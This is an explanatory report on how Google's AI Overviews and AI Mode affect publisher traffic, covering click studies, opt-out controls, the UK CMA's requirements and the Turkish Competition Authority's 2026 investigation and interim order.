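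Comparisons over time have a different weakness from Pew's, because traffic can also change from one year to the next when Google updates its rankings, when there is more or less big news, or when readers move to other services. PPC Land described a study in which wider access to ChatGPT's search feature led people to use traditional search engines less, so a site could lose Google visitors to a chatbot even if no Overview appeared. The British association's figures are a little more informative than most because the brands' rankings had stayed the same. That rules out ranking changes as an explanation, but people may still have changed what they search for.

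Links in AI answers bring some visitors. Agarwal and Sen found that links inside Overviews accounted for about 8% of all clicks. At one site, Google's AI features supplied an estimated 21% of clicks (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). The site made this estimate by withdrawing from the features, and its ordinary links may have gained some clicks as a result.

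### Google's reply

Google says Pew's data do not reflect the whole search experience (Küstür, 2026). According to the company, Overviews lead people to search more and ask longer, more complex questions, and they put more links on the page. It also says that visitors who arrive from Overviews stay longer on the sites they open. Google has described total clicks from ordinary results as stable.

Total clicks could stay the same even if each search leads to fewer of them, but after a 19% fall in clicks per search, the number of searches would have to rise by about 23%. In the experiment, people made about 98 searches in two weeks with Overviews and 93 without them. That difference could easily be due to chance. The margin of error includes both a substantial increase and a small decrease, so the experiment doesn't settle whether Overviews lead people to search more. Two weeks may also be too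 short for people to change how often they search.

News sites could also lose visitors while total clicks stay the same, if people click on shops, forums or videos instead. Google could settle much of this by publishing clicks by type of site, for searches with and without Overviews. Küstür noted that Google does not release click numbers for individual publishers or details of how their traffic has changed.

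The evidence on click quality is less favourable to Google. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) reports that the revised experiment found no measurable difference in time on the site, in how many people left immediately, or in how many returned to the search page. If Overviews had satisfied the casual visitors and left only the interested ones, those who still clicked should have stayed longer.

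This evidence came too late for an American antitrust case against Google. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta declined to give publishers more control over how Google's AI products use their pages, and noted that he had heard "no testimony from a single publisher". Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, argues that the experiment dismantles Google's main defence. This argument is fair on click quality, at least among American desktop users, but overstated on the total number of clicks.

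### Forecasts

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at the University of Oxford, surveyed media executives, who expected search traffic to fall by 43% over three years, or about 17% a year. This forecast is separate from Similarweb's 43%, which is an estimate of the share of searches that already show an Overview.

Forecasts of click-through can go wrong quickly. In September 2025, Seer Interactive predicted that it would keep falling, and a model based on the company's data for the end of the year predicted the same for 2026. Click-through then rose in January and February. The executives could still prove too optimistic if AI Mode keeps growing, because it reduces clicks more than AI Overviews do.

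### Turkey since February

Turkish newspapers had to rely on foreign figures when the features arrived. Gazete Vatan's *Google'ın tepki çeken yapay zeka kararı! Gazetecilik tehlikede mi?* (2026), whose title ends with "Is journalism in danger?", appeared on 11 March, four days after the features reportedly became fully available. It said that some news sites in the European Union had lost up to 50% of their visitors after AI Mode launched there, and that commentators expected a similar effect in Turkey. It also reported complaints from users who couldn't turn the feature off.

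AI Mode alone is very unlikely to have caused a 50% loss, given how few searches it handled in SparkToro's American data. If the European figure is accurate, AI Overviews or something unrelated must explain most of the loss. The figure is also "up to" 50%, so it describes the worst-affected sites.

By August, the discussion had turned to which visits were worth keeping. Topçular (2026), in *Hepsi için akılcı, herkes için yıkıcı*, a column in the business newspaper Dünya, argued that the age of traffic was over for online news, and that part of the lost traffic had gone to commodity content produced for search engines rather than to journalism. Gazete Vatan, for example, has a section for prayer times, which an AI answer can replace completely. But advertising on such pages can help pay for reporting, so losing their traffic could still mean fewer journalists.

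Topçular also warned that if Google decisively wins the consumer AI market, within a few years it will not have to pay anyone. Payments matter more to publishers as visits decline, because the payments would have to replace income that sites used to earn from their own readers.

Google's gradual release could have produced good data on Turkey, because some people there got the features before others. If Google chose the first users at random, it could compare the two groups' clicks much as Agarwal and Sen did. Publishers can only compare their own figures from before and after February, which would at least show how large the change was. Nobody has published how often Overviews appear on Turkish searches, so the effect could be larger or smaller than in the United States.

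### Advertising inside AI Mode

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people clicked on 0.02 ads per search whether or not they saw the Overview. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, apparently kept its ad clicks while websites lost visits. The result is imprecise because ad clicks are rare. The study also had fewer participants than the roughly 1,500 planned in its registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026).

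Google also sells advertising inside AI Mode. On 28 October 2026, it announced that it was extending this advertising to ten countries, which Küstür lists as Australia, Canada, India, Kenya, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore. Google planned to add Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom before the end of the year, but gave no date for Turkey. Many people use English in all ten countries, which may be one reason Google chose them first.

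Advertisers can enter the auctions for AI Mode with their existing search and shopping campaigns, so they do not need a separate one. Google uses both the user's question and the generated answer to match ads. In the United States, ads can now also appear after follow-up questions. Someone who asks for honeymoon ideas and then asks which destination is cheapest in October could see a hotel ad, although neither question mentions hotels.

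Google says that it labels ads as sponsored and that payment does not affect the rest of the answer. It also says that users click on sponsored and unsponsored product listings in AI Mode at similar rates, based on internal American data from 20 August to 3 September. If so, a shop that used to get free visits from Google might have to pay for some of them.

A news site's or travel blog's article may help Google answer the honeymoon question, but the hotel's advertising money goes to Google, and the site earns nothing from its own ads unless the user clicks through. In Turkey, AI Mode can already reduce a site's visits, even though Google has not announced any ads in AI Mode there.

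## How publishers can refuse, and what Google pays

Since 31 August 2026, website owners worldwide, including in Turkey, have been able to opt out of AI Overviews and AI Mode while staying in Google's ordinary search results. Before Google built this control, a site could leave the AI answers only by giving up some or all of its visibility in search. A site that opts out loses its links in the answers, and Google can still write similar answers from other sites' pages. Google is also testing payments to about 100 publishers, but the terms are unclear.

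### The controls one by one

Site owners give Google instructions in two main ways. A text file called robots.txt lists the parts of a site that each crawler may fetch. Tags in a page's code limit what Google may do with the page after fetching it.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined these controls when it proposed new rules for Google. According to the CMA's *Consultation* (2026), Google's main crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for ordinary results, for AI answers and for developing AI models. A site owner therefore can't allow Googlebot for search and block it for AI.

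The table shows what each control does. None of them treats AI Overviews and AI Mode differently.

| Control | Ordinary results | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Training of Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule against Googlebot | Page disappears or shows only as a bare link | Blocks the page's content | Stops new collection by Googlebot |
| *noindex* | Page disappears | Blocks the page | Unclear |
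| *nosnippet* | Link stays, but without an extract | Blocks the page's content | No stated effect |
| *data-nosnippet* | Hides a marked passage from the extract | Blocks the marked passage | No stated effect |
| *max-snippet* | Limits the length of the extract | Limits how much text Google can use | No stated effect |
| Google-Extended | No effect | Doesn't remove the page | Blocks use in future training |
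| Search generative AI control (new in 2026) | No effect on ranking | Blocks the whole site or a section of it | No effect |

The tags work only if Googlebot can read them. If an owner adds *noindex* to a page but also blocks it in robots.txt, the bare link may stay in the results because Googlebot never reads the tag. Changes can also be slow, since Google says it may take several days to several months to crawl a page again.

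Site owners can add two lines to robots.txt, `User-agent: Google-Extended` and `Disallow: /`, to refuse the use of their pages for training future Gemini models and for grounding in products outside Search, such as the Gemini app. Google-Extended is a name for controlling how Google uses pages that Googlebot has already fetched, not a crawler.

Google-Extended's name has misled people since Google introduced it in 2023. Google told Search Engine Roundtable at the time that it did not apply to the Search Generative Experience, the experiment that became AI Overviews. A site that wanted to stay out had to block Googlebot completely. Google now also directs site owners to Google-Extended if they want to limit training of the models behind its AI search features, but Google-Extended still doesn't keep a page out of the answers or remove text from a model that Google has already trained.

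### What the older controls cost

Before 2026, *nosnippet* was the closest thing to a separate opt-out. It kept a page's text out of the AI answers and left the link in the ordinary results. But the link lost its description, which helps people decide whether to click.

Google itself found that showing less detail about publishers' pages reduced their traffic by 45%. It published the study in February 2019, while campaigning against a European copyright law. The CMA used this figure as evidence that the existing controls did not give publishers a real choice. The study predates AI answers, and the test only roughly matched the effect of *nosnippet*, so the loss today could be larger or smaller.

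The invented Turkish news site from the previous section lost 160,000 monthly visits and had 840,000 left. If it responded by using *nosnippet* and that cut its remaining traffic by 45%, it would lose another 378,000 visits and have 462,000 left.

### From a "huge engineering project" to a switch

On 28 January 2026, the day the CMA opened its consultation, Google said it was "exploring" a way for sites to opt out of only the AI features. In *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, Google warned that new controls must not break Search or make it confusing.

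On 11 February, a senior Google executive told a publishing conference in London that a clean opt-out from AI Overviews was a "huge engineering project". PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* explains that the difficulty was keeping pages out of AI Overviews and AI Mode while still indexing and ranking them normally.

The claim has some basis, since Google has to apply the exclusion to every search behind an answer and to answers it has stored for reuse. But the basic task is to check a list of excluded sites before passing retrieved text to Gemini. That seems feasible for Google, which already obeyed *nosnippet* on individual pages.

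Google then moved quickly. By 18 March, it had said it was "developing" the control, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google "Developing" Opt-Out of Generative AI Features in Search* reported. It began testing with some British site owners on 3 June, 16 weeks after the executive's remark. The control reached some sites elsewhere in July, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* (2026), and all websites worldwide by 31 August. The project may still have been large, but pressure from a regulator evidently helped speed it up.

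### What the British requirement demands

The CMA can impose binding rules on Google because it designated the company in October 2025 as having "strategic market status" in search, meaning substantial and entrenched market power. On 3 June 2026, it used this power for the first time. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to:

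- let publishers withhold their pages from both the grounding and the training of its generative AI, inside and outside Search
- offer the grounding control in Search for single directories and single pages
- avoid getting round a refusal by acquiring the same content elsewhere
- give publishers clear figures on how users engage with their content in AI answers
- take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately
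- avoid penalising sites that refuse, for example by ranking them lower in ordinary results.

Most of these duties took effect on 3 December 2026, and the duty to offer a control for single pages takes effect on 3 March 2027. It is unclear whether Google met the December deadline in full.

The ban on getting content elsewhere exempts open-source datasets, which Google may use even if they contain pages that a publisher has withheld. Many publishers objected because the legal status of some of these datasets is disputed. The CMA replied that its rules concern content that Google crawls, and that anyone can use an open dataset.

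Publishers and Google disagreed about much of the design. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which gives the reasons for the decision, sets out both sides:

| Issue | What publishers argued | What Google argued | What the CMA decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode | The features work differently, and sites may feel unable to leave Overviews | The two increasingly form one experience | One control is enough |
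| Control over single pages | Sites could choose more precisely and negotiate better | It would require constant recrawling and make results inconsistent | Google must provide it |
| Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | Google could use withheld pages this way instead | It is unrelated to lost visits, and a block could harm ranking | The control must cover it, but not text already in a model |
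| Separate crawlers for search and AI | Owners could see and check each use | It would be an extreme measure with high costs | It would be about as effective but cost more, so Google need not do it |
| Information about accuracy | Google should disclose more about how it credits sources | Rivals would learn sensitive information | Google must explain how it measures accuracy, but need not publish the results |

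The last decision affects readers as well as publishers. The CMA's draft would have required Google to publish accuracy figures, which could have added official data to outside auditors' estimates of error rates. The regulator dropped the requirement partly because it would have applied only to Google, so users could not have compared its answers with those of its competitors. It also said it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than similar services.

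Google also argued that separate choices for training and grounding outside Search would let publishers free-ride, by allowing grounding, which brings visitors, while refusing the training that makes the product possible. Publishers could say much the same about an AI answer that uses their reporting and keeps the reader on Google. The CMA did not require separate choices, because it saw no evidence that publishers needed them.

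### Using the control from Turkey

The new control is in Search Console, Google's free dashboard for website owners. Google's help page *Search generative AI control* says it covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI features in Discover, the feed of suggested articles in the Google app. Google includes every site's content in these features by default.

A site's owner can exclude the whole site, or register a section as a separate property and give it its own setting. A Turkish newspaper could, for example, exclude its investigations but not its prayer times. Exclusion generally takes a day or two, though copies stored in Google's systems can last longer.

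The switch leaves several other uses in place:

- Google can still use the site's text to help Search understand language and queries.
- Product data that a shop supplies through Merchant Center can still appear.
- Training continues unless the owner also uses Google-Extended.

A publisher who wants to refuse both AI answers and training therefore needs two controls.

Turkish sites can use the switch because Google chose to offer it to "all websites worldwide", in the words of a Google note quoted by Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026). The British rules protect publishers of any nationality, but only in answers shown to people in the UK, so a newspaper in Istanbul can rely on them when someone searches in London but not in Ankara. For searches in Turkey, the newspaper depends on Google's willingness to offer the switch and on whatever the Turkish interim order of November requires.

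The CMA anticipated that publishers might fear retaliation in other countries. It banned penalties partly because Google could rank a site lower elsewhere for refusing in Britain.

Site owners can now better estimate what they would lose by leaving Google's AI answers. Google's first reports on these answers showed how often a site's pages appeared, but not how many people clicked. The CMA's *Publisher CR Interpretative Notes* call for figures on clicks and click-through rates, separate from the rest of search. The latest version of Google's guide tells owners how to use click-through data and check how often answers on a topic link to their site.

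The reports combine figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, so a publisher can't tell whether AI Mode sends it fewer visitors than Overviews do. Google told the CMA that separate figures would be volatile and would not reflect how people move between the two. No click report can show how many people would have visited a publisher's site if Google had not answered their question.

### Why one site gains little by leaving

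Suppose five Turkish travel sites have lists of visa-free honeymoon destinations, and Google uses all five to write an answer. If one site opts out, Google can write nearly the same answer from the other four. The site loses its link, and users still have less reason to visit it. Google acknowledges on its help page that content from other sites "may appear similar to yours".

The table roughly estimates this for the invented news site. It assumes that the site loses either 8% of its visits, the share of clicks that went to links inside Overviews in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, or 21%, the estimate from the site that withdrew. It also assumes that none of the lost readers click the site's ordinary link instead.

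| What happens | Visits a month |
|---|---|
| The site stays in the AI answers | 840,000 |
| It leaves alone and loses 8% | 773,000 |
| It leaves alone and loses 21% | 664,000 |
| All sites leave and Google stops showing Overviews | 1,000,000 |

Sites would all do better if they left together, but each one does better by staying, whatever the others do, unless its departure makes Google's answers noticeably worse. Thousands of competing sites would find it hard to organise a joint withdrawal, and an agreement to leave could itself raise competition concerns.

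A site with exclusive material is in a stronger position. If a newspaper withholds its own investigation from Google's AI features, Google may have nothing to summarise. But the newspaper could lose that advantage within hours if other sites rewrite the story and remain in those features.

A news site that opts out could lose its place in Top Stories carousels inside AI Overviews, as well as its links in the text. Search Engine Journal's *What opting out of Google's AI Search features means now* reported in August that NewzDash, which sells visibility tracking to publishers, had found such carousels in some American AI Overviews. It is unclear whether Google also includes them in Turkey.

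The CMA gave all publishers the same choice, partly so that sites that opt out would not lose visitors to rivals that can't. They can still lose visitors to rivals that choose to stay. Several respondents told the regulator that publishers might not dare to opt out because AI Overviews were so prominent.

Google argues that the control already gives it an incentive to treat publishers well, since they can leave if it credits them badly or misstates their work. That incentive exists only if Google believes they might leave. In data from 13 news publishers, the CMA found that Google supplied 37% of online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined. A small site's threat to give up even part of that traffic is hard to believe, though a large news agency's is more credible.

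On 23 July, Demirel (2026) reported in *Haber siteleri Google’a içerik erişimini kesebilir* that Reuters, Politico, USA Today, The Economist, the magazine company People Inc. and Reddit were considering whether to limit or completely block Google's AI use of their content. They had made no joint or final decision, and their discussions centred on the use of their content, traffic and payment. It is unclear whether any of them has left since then.

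### The payment pilot

Google is testing a programme that pays publishers when its AI search features use their content. DonanımHaber's *Google, yapay zeka arama sonuçları için yayıncılara ödeme yapacak*, which was online by 1 October 2026, puts the number of publishers at about 100. Google could still change or drop the pilot, although the article's headline says it "will pay" publishers for AI search results.

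The amounts and the method of calculation are unclear, and both matter more than the number of publishers. A fixed annual fee would give a newspaper a predictable income, while a fee for each answer would depend on Google's count of how often it used a page, which is hard to define when one answer draws on many pages. Google told the CMA that it was difficult even to decide which sources had made a "significant contribution" to an answer. The regulator agreed that the term was ambiguous and removed it from its guidance.

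It is also unclear whether any Turkish publisher takes part. If Google pays only large publishers whose departure it would notice, the travel blogs and local news sites it also uses for its answers will get nothing.

The British requirement doesn't oblige Google to pay. The CMA said the opt-out would put publishers "in a stronger position to negotiate content deals". DMG Media and the consumer group Which? wanted faster work on fair terms, including payment. The CMA replied that it would monitor whether Google made deals and would bring forward further measures if necessary.

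Publishers' bargaining position also depends on competition in search. As long as Google has no strong rival, a publisher that refuses its terms has few other ways to reach people who search. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American research centre, argued in its comments on the CMA's wider set of proposals that the proposals would do little to give rival search engines the data or distribution they need to compete (KGI, 2026).

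### Preferred sources

Google's other response is to help readers find the sites they already like. In August 2026, it introduced a button that publishers can put on their pages. A reader who clicks it adds the site to their "preferred sources", and Google shows that site more often in Top Stories, AI Overviews and AI Mode.

Teknolojioku's *Google, yayıncılardan trafik kaybını önlemek için yeni araçlar sunuyor* (2026) reported that users had chosen 345,000 different preferred sources since May. Turkish sites can take part, and Teknolojioku's own page invites readers to add it. According to Google, people are twice as likely to click on a site they have chosen. That figure doesn't show how many visits the feature adds, because people choose sites they already enjoy and would probably have clicked on them more often anyway.

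The button should help a newspaper with loyal readers more than a travel blog that people visit once. It may also give publishers more to lose by opting out, since a site that does so presumably can't appear in AI answers even for readers who have chosen it.

Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* presents several ways its AI features send people to websites, including preferred sources, more links within the text, previews of linked pages and labels for publications a reader subscribes to. These changes could recover some of the lost clicks, but the post gives no figures for their effect.

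### The French complaint

Yıldız (2026), in *Google’ın yapay zeka hamlesine Fransız basından rest*, reported on 12 August that APIG, an alliance representing about 300 French newspapers, had filed a complaint with France's competition authority about AI Overviews and AI Mode. APIG argued that the features reduced publishers' traffic and that Google had not negotiated fairly over the use of their content. AI Mode's list of supported countries still did not include France in June, so either Google launched AI Mode there over the summer or the complaint included a feature that was not yet available in France.

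The second part of the complaint concerns unequal bargaining power, which an opt-out can't fix. European copyright law already lets press publishers refuse certain online uses of their work or charge for them. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, who responded to the British consultation, argued that Google's bargaining power had undermined this right because publishers could not afford to refuse. They proposed mandatory licensing, which would let Google use the content but require it to pay. The CMA kept the opt-out and left payment for later. If the French authority accepts APIG's complaint, it will have to decide what counts as a fair negotiation when only Google can easily walk away.

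## The Turkish competition case against Google's AI answers

On 2 November 2026, the Turkish Competition Authority announced that it was investigating whether Google had abused a dominant position through AI Overviews and AI Mode. It also announced an interim measure requiring Google to change how it uses news publishers' content in both features. The measure covers discrimination, the right to refuse, and the value of that content, a question the British regulator left for later. The public notice, which is three paragraphs and a list, doesn't explain how Google should comply.

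### The law and the stages of a case

The Competition Board, the Competition Authority's decision-making body, applies Turkey's main competition law, Act No. 4054 on the Protection of Competition. Article 6 prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position, which means having enough market power to act largely independently of competitors and customers. A company may legally hold such a position, but may not use it to shut out competitors, impose unfair terms or treat comparable customers differently.

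A case usually starts with a preliminary inquiry. The Authority's staff have 30 days to report, and the Board then has ten days to decide whether to open a full investigation under Article 41. When the Board opened an earlier investigation into Google in 2018, it called the preliminary findings "serious and sufficient", according to a statement reproduced by the trade news site SteelRadar. That standard is much lower than the one for proving an abuse.

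Article 9 allows the Board to impose an interim measure if serious and irreparable harm is likely before its final decision. The measure has to preserve the situation that existed before the suspected infringement, and it can't go further than the final decision could. Lost advertising income alone might not count as irreparable, since Google could repay it later. A newspaper's closure would be a stronger example of irreparable harm, because compensation would not bring back its staff or readers.

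The Board can fine a company up to 10% of its annual gross revenue for an abuse, and 0.05% for each day that it fails to comply with an interim measure. After 200 days, the daily fines would equal the maximum fine for the abuse itself.

Fines can be far below the maximum. Erdem & Erdem's *Rekabet Hukuku Bülteni 2026 Birinci Çeyrek* (2026), a Turkish law firm's bulletin, describes a case about illegal agreements in which the Board reduced the fines by 80%. In December 2024, the Board fined Google about 2.6 billion lira under Article 6 for abusing its dominance in software that publishers use to manage advertisements. That was about $75 million at the time, or roughly 0.02% of the 2023 worldwide revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. An order to change how a product works could matter more to Google than a fine of that size.

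### What happened on each date

On 27 August 2026, six months after the Turkish launch, the Board opened a preliminary inquiry. *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the Authority's notice, which numbers that decision 26-31/932-M. The Board imposed the interim measure on 8 October. It probably opened the investigation at the same meeting, because the notice describes the measure as an addition to opening the investigation. The 42-day gap between the two dates is also close to the 40 days that the Act allows for a preliminary inquiry and the decision that follows.

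The Authority announced the decisions on 2 November. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish watchdog opens probe into Google’s AI-generated summaries* gives that date as the start of the investigation. But the order was already almost two months old in early December, not one month old, which matters for any deadline it contains.

The names in Turkish reports may also confuse readers, because the Authority calls AI Overviews *Yapay Zekâ Önizlemeleri* ("AI previews"), while Google calls them *AI Bakışı*.

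### Lost traffic

The first of the inquiry's four questions was whether the two features had changed how people look for information and so reduced visits to news publishers and other content creators. The American experiments make this effect likely, but the Board would need evidence from Turkey. The Board is better placed than publishers to get that evidence because it can require Google to hand over data, including clicks from the weeks when only some users in Turkey had the features.

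Even a large fall in visits would not prove an abuse. If Google displays prayer times directly, a newspaper's prayer-times page loses visitors because users get what they want sooner, and competition law does not protect a company from a better product. The Board would have to connect the loss to Google's market power, for example by showing that Google built its answers from articles whose publishers had no realistic way to refuse.

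Google could reply that Turkish sites have been able to opt out since 31 August. If opting out is a real choice, the argument against Google is strongest for the roughly six months between the launch and that date. Publishers could answer that a site gains little by opting out on its own.

The interim order does not directly address lost traffic. It does not require Google to show fewer Overviews, move them down the page or add links to them.

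### Unfair terms for publishers

The inquiry also examined whether Google's agreements with news publishers about the use of their content contained unfair terms. According to Rijo, the notice does not name any publishers or describe any agreements. Competition lawyers call imposing unfair terms exploitative conduct, because the company takes advantage of those it deals with instead of shutting out its rivals.

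The Board would need to estimate fair terms, which in principle are those publishers could have obtained if Google had faced strong competition. It could look at what AI companies pay for news in other countries, or at Google's own payment pilot. But such deals are often confidential, and the price of an international news agency's archive is a poor guide to what a local paper in Trabzon should receive.

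Many Turkish sites probably have no such agreement, and Google uses their pages without paying. The order covers Google's use of the content and the contract terms for it, so it seems to protect these sites too.

### Discrimination between publishers

The Board also asked whether Google treated news publishers differently when it selected sources for the AI answers or offered licensing agreements. Different treatment breaks the law only if the publishers are in comparable positions and Google has no good reason for the difference.

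This will be harder to judge for the selection of sources, because a search engine has to select some pages over others, and an accurate article should appear more often than a careless one. Near-identical pages would provide better evidence. If two newspapers publish the same agency report within a minute of each other, and Google almost always links to the same newspaper across hundreds of such stories, Google should be able to explain why. The reason could still be innocent, such as one site loading faster.

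Licensing agreements are easier to compare because there are fewer of them and each has written terms. Google might justify paying a large newspaper more per month if it uses more of that newspaper's articles. Offering an agreement to one national newspaper but not to a similar competitor would be harder to justify.

The Board is also examining possible discrimination by Google in another case, over how it bills advertisers. It opened the investigation on 5 March 2026, and the Turkish Competition Authority's *A decision to Launch an Investigation on the Economic Unity* (2026) announced it on 3 April. Google bills some Turkish advertisers through its Irish company, which makes them liable for a withholding tax. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Authority announced investigation into Google over alleged discriminatory billing practices* (2026), the Board is investigating whether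 this creates discriminatory differences in cost. The Board can calculate any such disadvantage in lira, but a link in an AI answer has no fixed price.

### Obstacles to rival chatbots

The remaining question was whether the features had exclusionary effects, meaning that they shut others out of the market. The question covered news publishers, other content creators and AI chatbots. Of these, only the chatbots compete directly with Google's AI products.

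Google can place its own AI answers at the top of a page that most Turkish internet users already visit, while rival chatbot companies have to persuade people to open a different website or app. Publishers also can't block Google's crawler without leaving its search results, but they lose much less by blocking a rival's.

To prove exclusion, the Board would have to show that these advantages make it significantly harder for chatbots to compete, not just that Google has them. Usage figures from before and after February would help, as would evidence that publishers block rivals but feel obliged to give Google access.

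Google could argue that it faces more competition than before because people now ask chatbots what they used to ask a search engine. This argument would weaken the claim that Google is dominant, but it would also support the view that chatbots are rivals Google has a reason to obstruct. The Board has found Google dominant in general search in earlier cases, so Google would have to show that chatbots have changed the market since then.

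The interim order does not cover this concern. The Board found a "strong suspicion" only of discriminatory and exploitative conduct towards news publishers, according to the Turkish text in Kısa Dalga's *Rekabet Kurulu’ndan Google hakkında soruşturma ve geçici tedbir kararı* (2026). Antitrust Intelligence's *Turkish Regulatory Pressure Mounts Over Google’s AI Features* (2026) describes the suspected conduct as "exclusionary and exploitative", which wrongly suggests that the order rests partly on the exclusion of rivals. The order could still help chatbots a little, because a publisher that can withhold its articles from Google's AI answers can offer another company articles that those answers can't use.

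### What Google has to do

Google must set conditions for using news publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode that do three things:

- They must not discriminate between news publishers.
- They must reflect the economic value of using the content.
- They must let publishers decide about this use without affecting their visibility or indexing in other Google services.

The conditions depend on one another. If the order only banned discrimination, Google could comply by paying nobody. An opt-out alone would let a small publisher refuse, but the publisher would still have little power to negotiate.

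The notice refers only to content that Google uses in the two search features, so the order doesn't seem to cover the training of Gemini or the separate Gemini app. Antitrust Intelligence writes that the inquiry also covers how Google selects content to train its AI systems, but the Turkish text describes content as a source for the answers.

### How to calculate the value

The notice does not explain how to calculate economic value. Haber's *Google'a Rekabet Kurumu freni! Yapay zekâ özetlerine adil paylaşım tedbiri geldi* (2026), from a Turkish news channel, describes the condition as being about payment. That is the natural reading, but the Turkish text requires conditions that "reflect" the value and does not mention money.

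The invented Turkish news site from earlier, which lost 160,000 visits a month and spends 90,000 lira, shows how much the method matters.

| Possible basis for payment | Monthly amount for the site |
|---|---|
| Advertising income lost because of AI Overviews | 16,000 lira |
| One-tenth of the site's costs, as Google's contribution to reporting | 9,000 lira |
| A share of Google's income from ads in AI Mode in Turkey | Nothing until Google shows ads there |
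| What other AI companies pay for similar content | Unclear |

Google could also argue that it already compensates publishers by sending them visitors, and that the site's remaining visits from Google, worth 84,000 lira a month, are more than enough. But most of those visits come from ordinary search results, and the order treats a publisher's position there as a separate matter. Only visits from links inside the AI answers should count as compensation for those answers. If these made up 8% of the site's visits from Google, the share in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, they would be worth about 6,700 lira a month.

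Compensation for lost visits pays most for the pages that AI answers can most easily replace. A newspaper might receive more for its prayer times than for a corruption investigation that took four months. A payment based on costs would avoid this, but it would reward expensive newsrooms whether or not Google used their work. It is also unclear who would settle a dispute between Google and a publisher over the amount.

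### Who counts as a news publisher

The public notice doesn't define a news publisher either. A national newspaper obviously qualifies, and a travel blog with a list of visa-free honeymoons presumably doesn't. Many sites fall somewhere in between:

- a one-person site that covers a single district
- a site that mostly copies agency reports
- the Turkish service of a foreign broadcaster
- a sports forum whose members break transfer news

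The Board could borrow a definition from Turkey's Press Law, which has covered internet news sites since 2022. This would give Google a clear list to work from, but it could exclude small or foreign publishers that don't meet the law's formal requirements. If the definition were broad enough to include any site with a news section, people could set up sites full of machine-written articles to collect payments.

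### Whether the existing switch is enough

Google's opt-out switch may already meet much of the third condition, and it reached all websites more than five weeks before the Board's order. The Board may have considered the switch inadequate, or wanted to require what Google had offered voluntarily so that Google couldn't withdraw it in Turkey.

Rijo asks how the order applies to a switch that controls both features. The order protects publishers' choices about content "in these services", which could mean a separate choice for each service or a single choice for both. The British regulator accepted a single control, but its decision does not bind the Turkish Board. Visibility in "other Google services" also needs a definition, because a Top Stories carousel inside an AI Overview is partly ordinary search and partly the AI answer.

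### Google's response and the next steps

As of 5 December 2026, Google does not appear to have commented publicly on the order, and there is no public sign of an appeal, a new contract for Turkish publishers or a change to the opt-out in Turkey. Rijo found no deadline or technical method in the notice, but the full decision sent to Google may contain both.

Google can challenge the order in an administrative court in Ankara, normally within 60 days of receiving it. The deadline is 7 December if Google received the order on the day of the decision, or 1 January 2027 if it received it on 2 November. The absence of a known appeal therefore doesn't mean that Google has accepted the order. If Google filed a case, the order would stay in force unless the court agreed to suspend it.

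The payment condition looks most open to challenge. An interim measure is supposed to preserve the earlier situation, and before February 2026 Google had no AI answers in Turkey to pay for. The Board could reply that fully restoring that situation would mean switching both features off, so the order is milder than Article 9 allows. A court might accept this, but the condition still imposes a new duty to pay for something that used to be free.

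The investigation should take six months, and the Board can extend it once by up to six more. Written defences and a hearing usually follow. The parties can shorten a case by offering commitments. Erdem & Erdem's *Competition Law Bulletin* (2026) describes a recent example involving Sahibinden, a large Turkish classified-advertising site. The Board imposed an interim measure that limited how Sahibinden steered users to its car-trading service, Otobid, and how it used their data there. It later accepted the company's commitments, made them binding and closed the investigation. Google could try to end its case this way by offering publishers a payment scheme of its own design.

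Google might also comply by withdrawing a service or content, as Meta did when it suspended its social network Threads in Turkey in April 2024 after the Board imposed an interim measure on the company. If Google removed all Turkish news from its AI answers, it would treat publishers equally and have no news content to pay for. Publishers would lose their links in those answers, and readers would get answers about Turkish politics based on forums, government pages and foreign media.

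### The 2024 decision on general search

The Turkish Competition Authority's *Google General Search Investigation Decision Announcement* (2024) describes an earlier investigation into whether Google used its dominance in general search to obstruct other websites through some features on its results page. The Board opened the investigation on 12 January 2023 and took its final decision on 25 June 2024, after a hearing.

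That case is more useful for estimating how long the new one might take than for predicting its outcome, because the AI case adds contracts, payment and rival chatbots, and AI Mode did not exist in 2024. The earlier investigation lasted more than 17 months. The advertising case that ended in the 2.6 billion lira fine took about 19 months, counting from the decision to open it on 18 May 2023 (Turkish Competition Authority, 2024). At that pace, the Board would decide on Google's AI answers in the spring of 2028. AI Mode has had at least three default models since it reached Turkey, so the final decision could concern a very different product. The interim order may therefore affect publishers more than the final decision.

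### The order against Meta

The closest precedent for the interim order is the Board's action against Meta over WhatsApp in the same year. The Board opened that investigation under Articles 6 and 41 on 14 May 2026, according to the Turkish Competition Authority's *It was Decided to Initiate an Investigation and Impose an Interim Measure* (2026). It announced the investigation on 5 June, which some reports again gave as the opening date.

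The Board found serious indications that Meta was preventing other companies' general-purpose chatbots from offering their services through WhatsApp. News Times' *Meta faces Turkish competition probe over AI practices* (2026) reported that the Board imposed the interim measure to prevent irreparable harm before the final decision. TRT World's *Meta faces Turkish competition probe over AI practices* reported that Meta had to let these chatbots operate on WhatsApp without de facto or economic barriers. Without the ban on economic barriers, Meta could have admitted its rivals but charged them so much that they left.

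Meta had one month to comply, according to Yeni Şafak's *Türkiye opens probe into Meta's AI practices, imposes interim measure* (2026). Outsiders can easily check compliance by trying to use a rival chatbot on WhatsApp. The order largely restored the access that chatbots had before Meta changed its rules in January 2026. The Google order has no published deadline, and nobody outside Google can easily see whether its terms reflect the value of an article.

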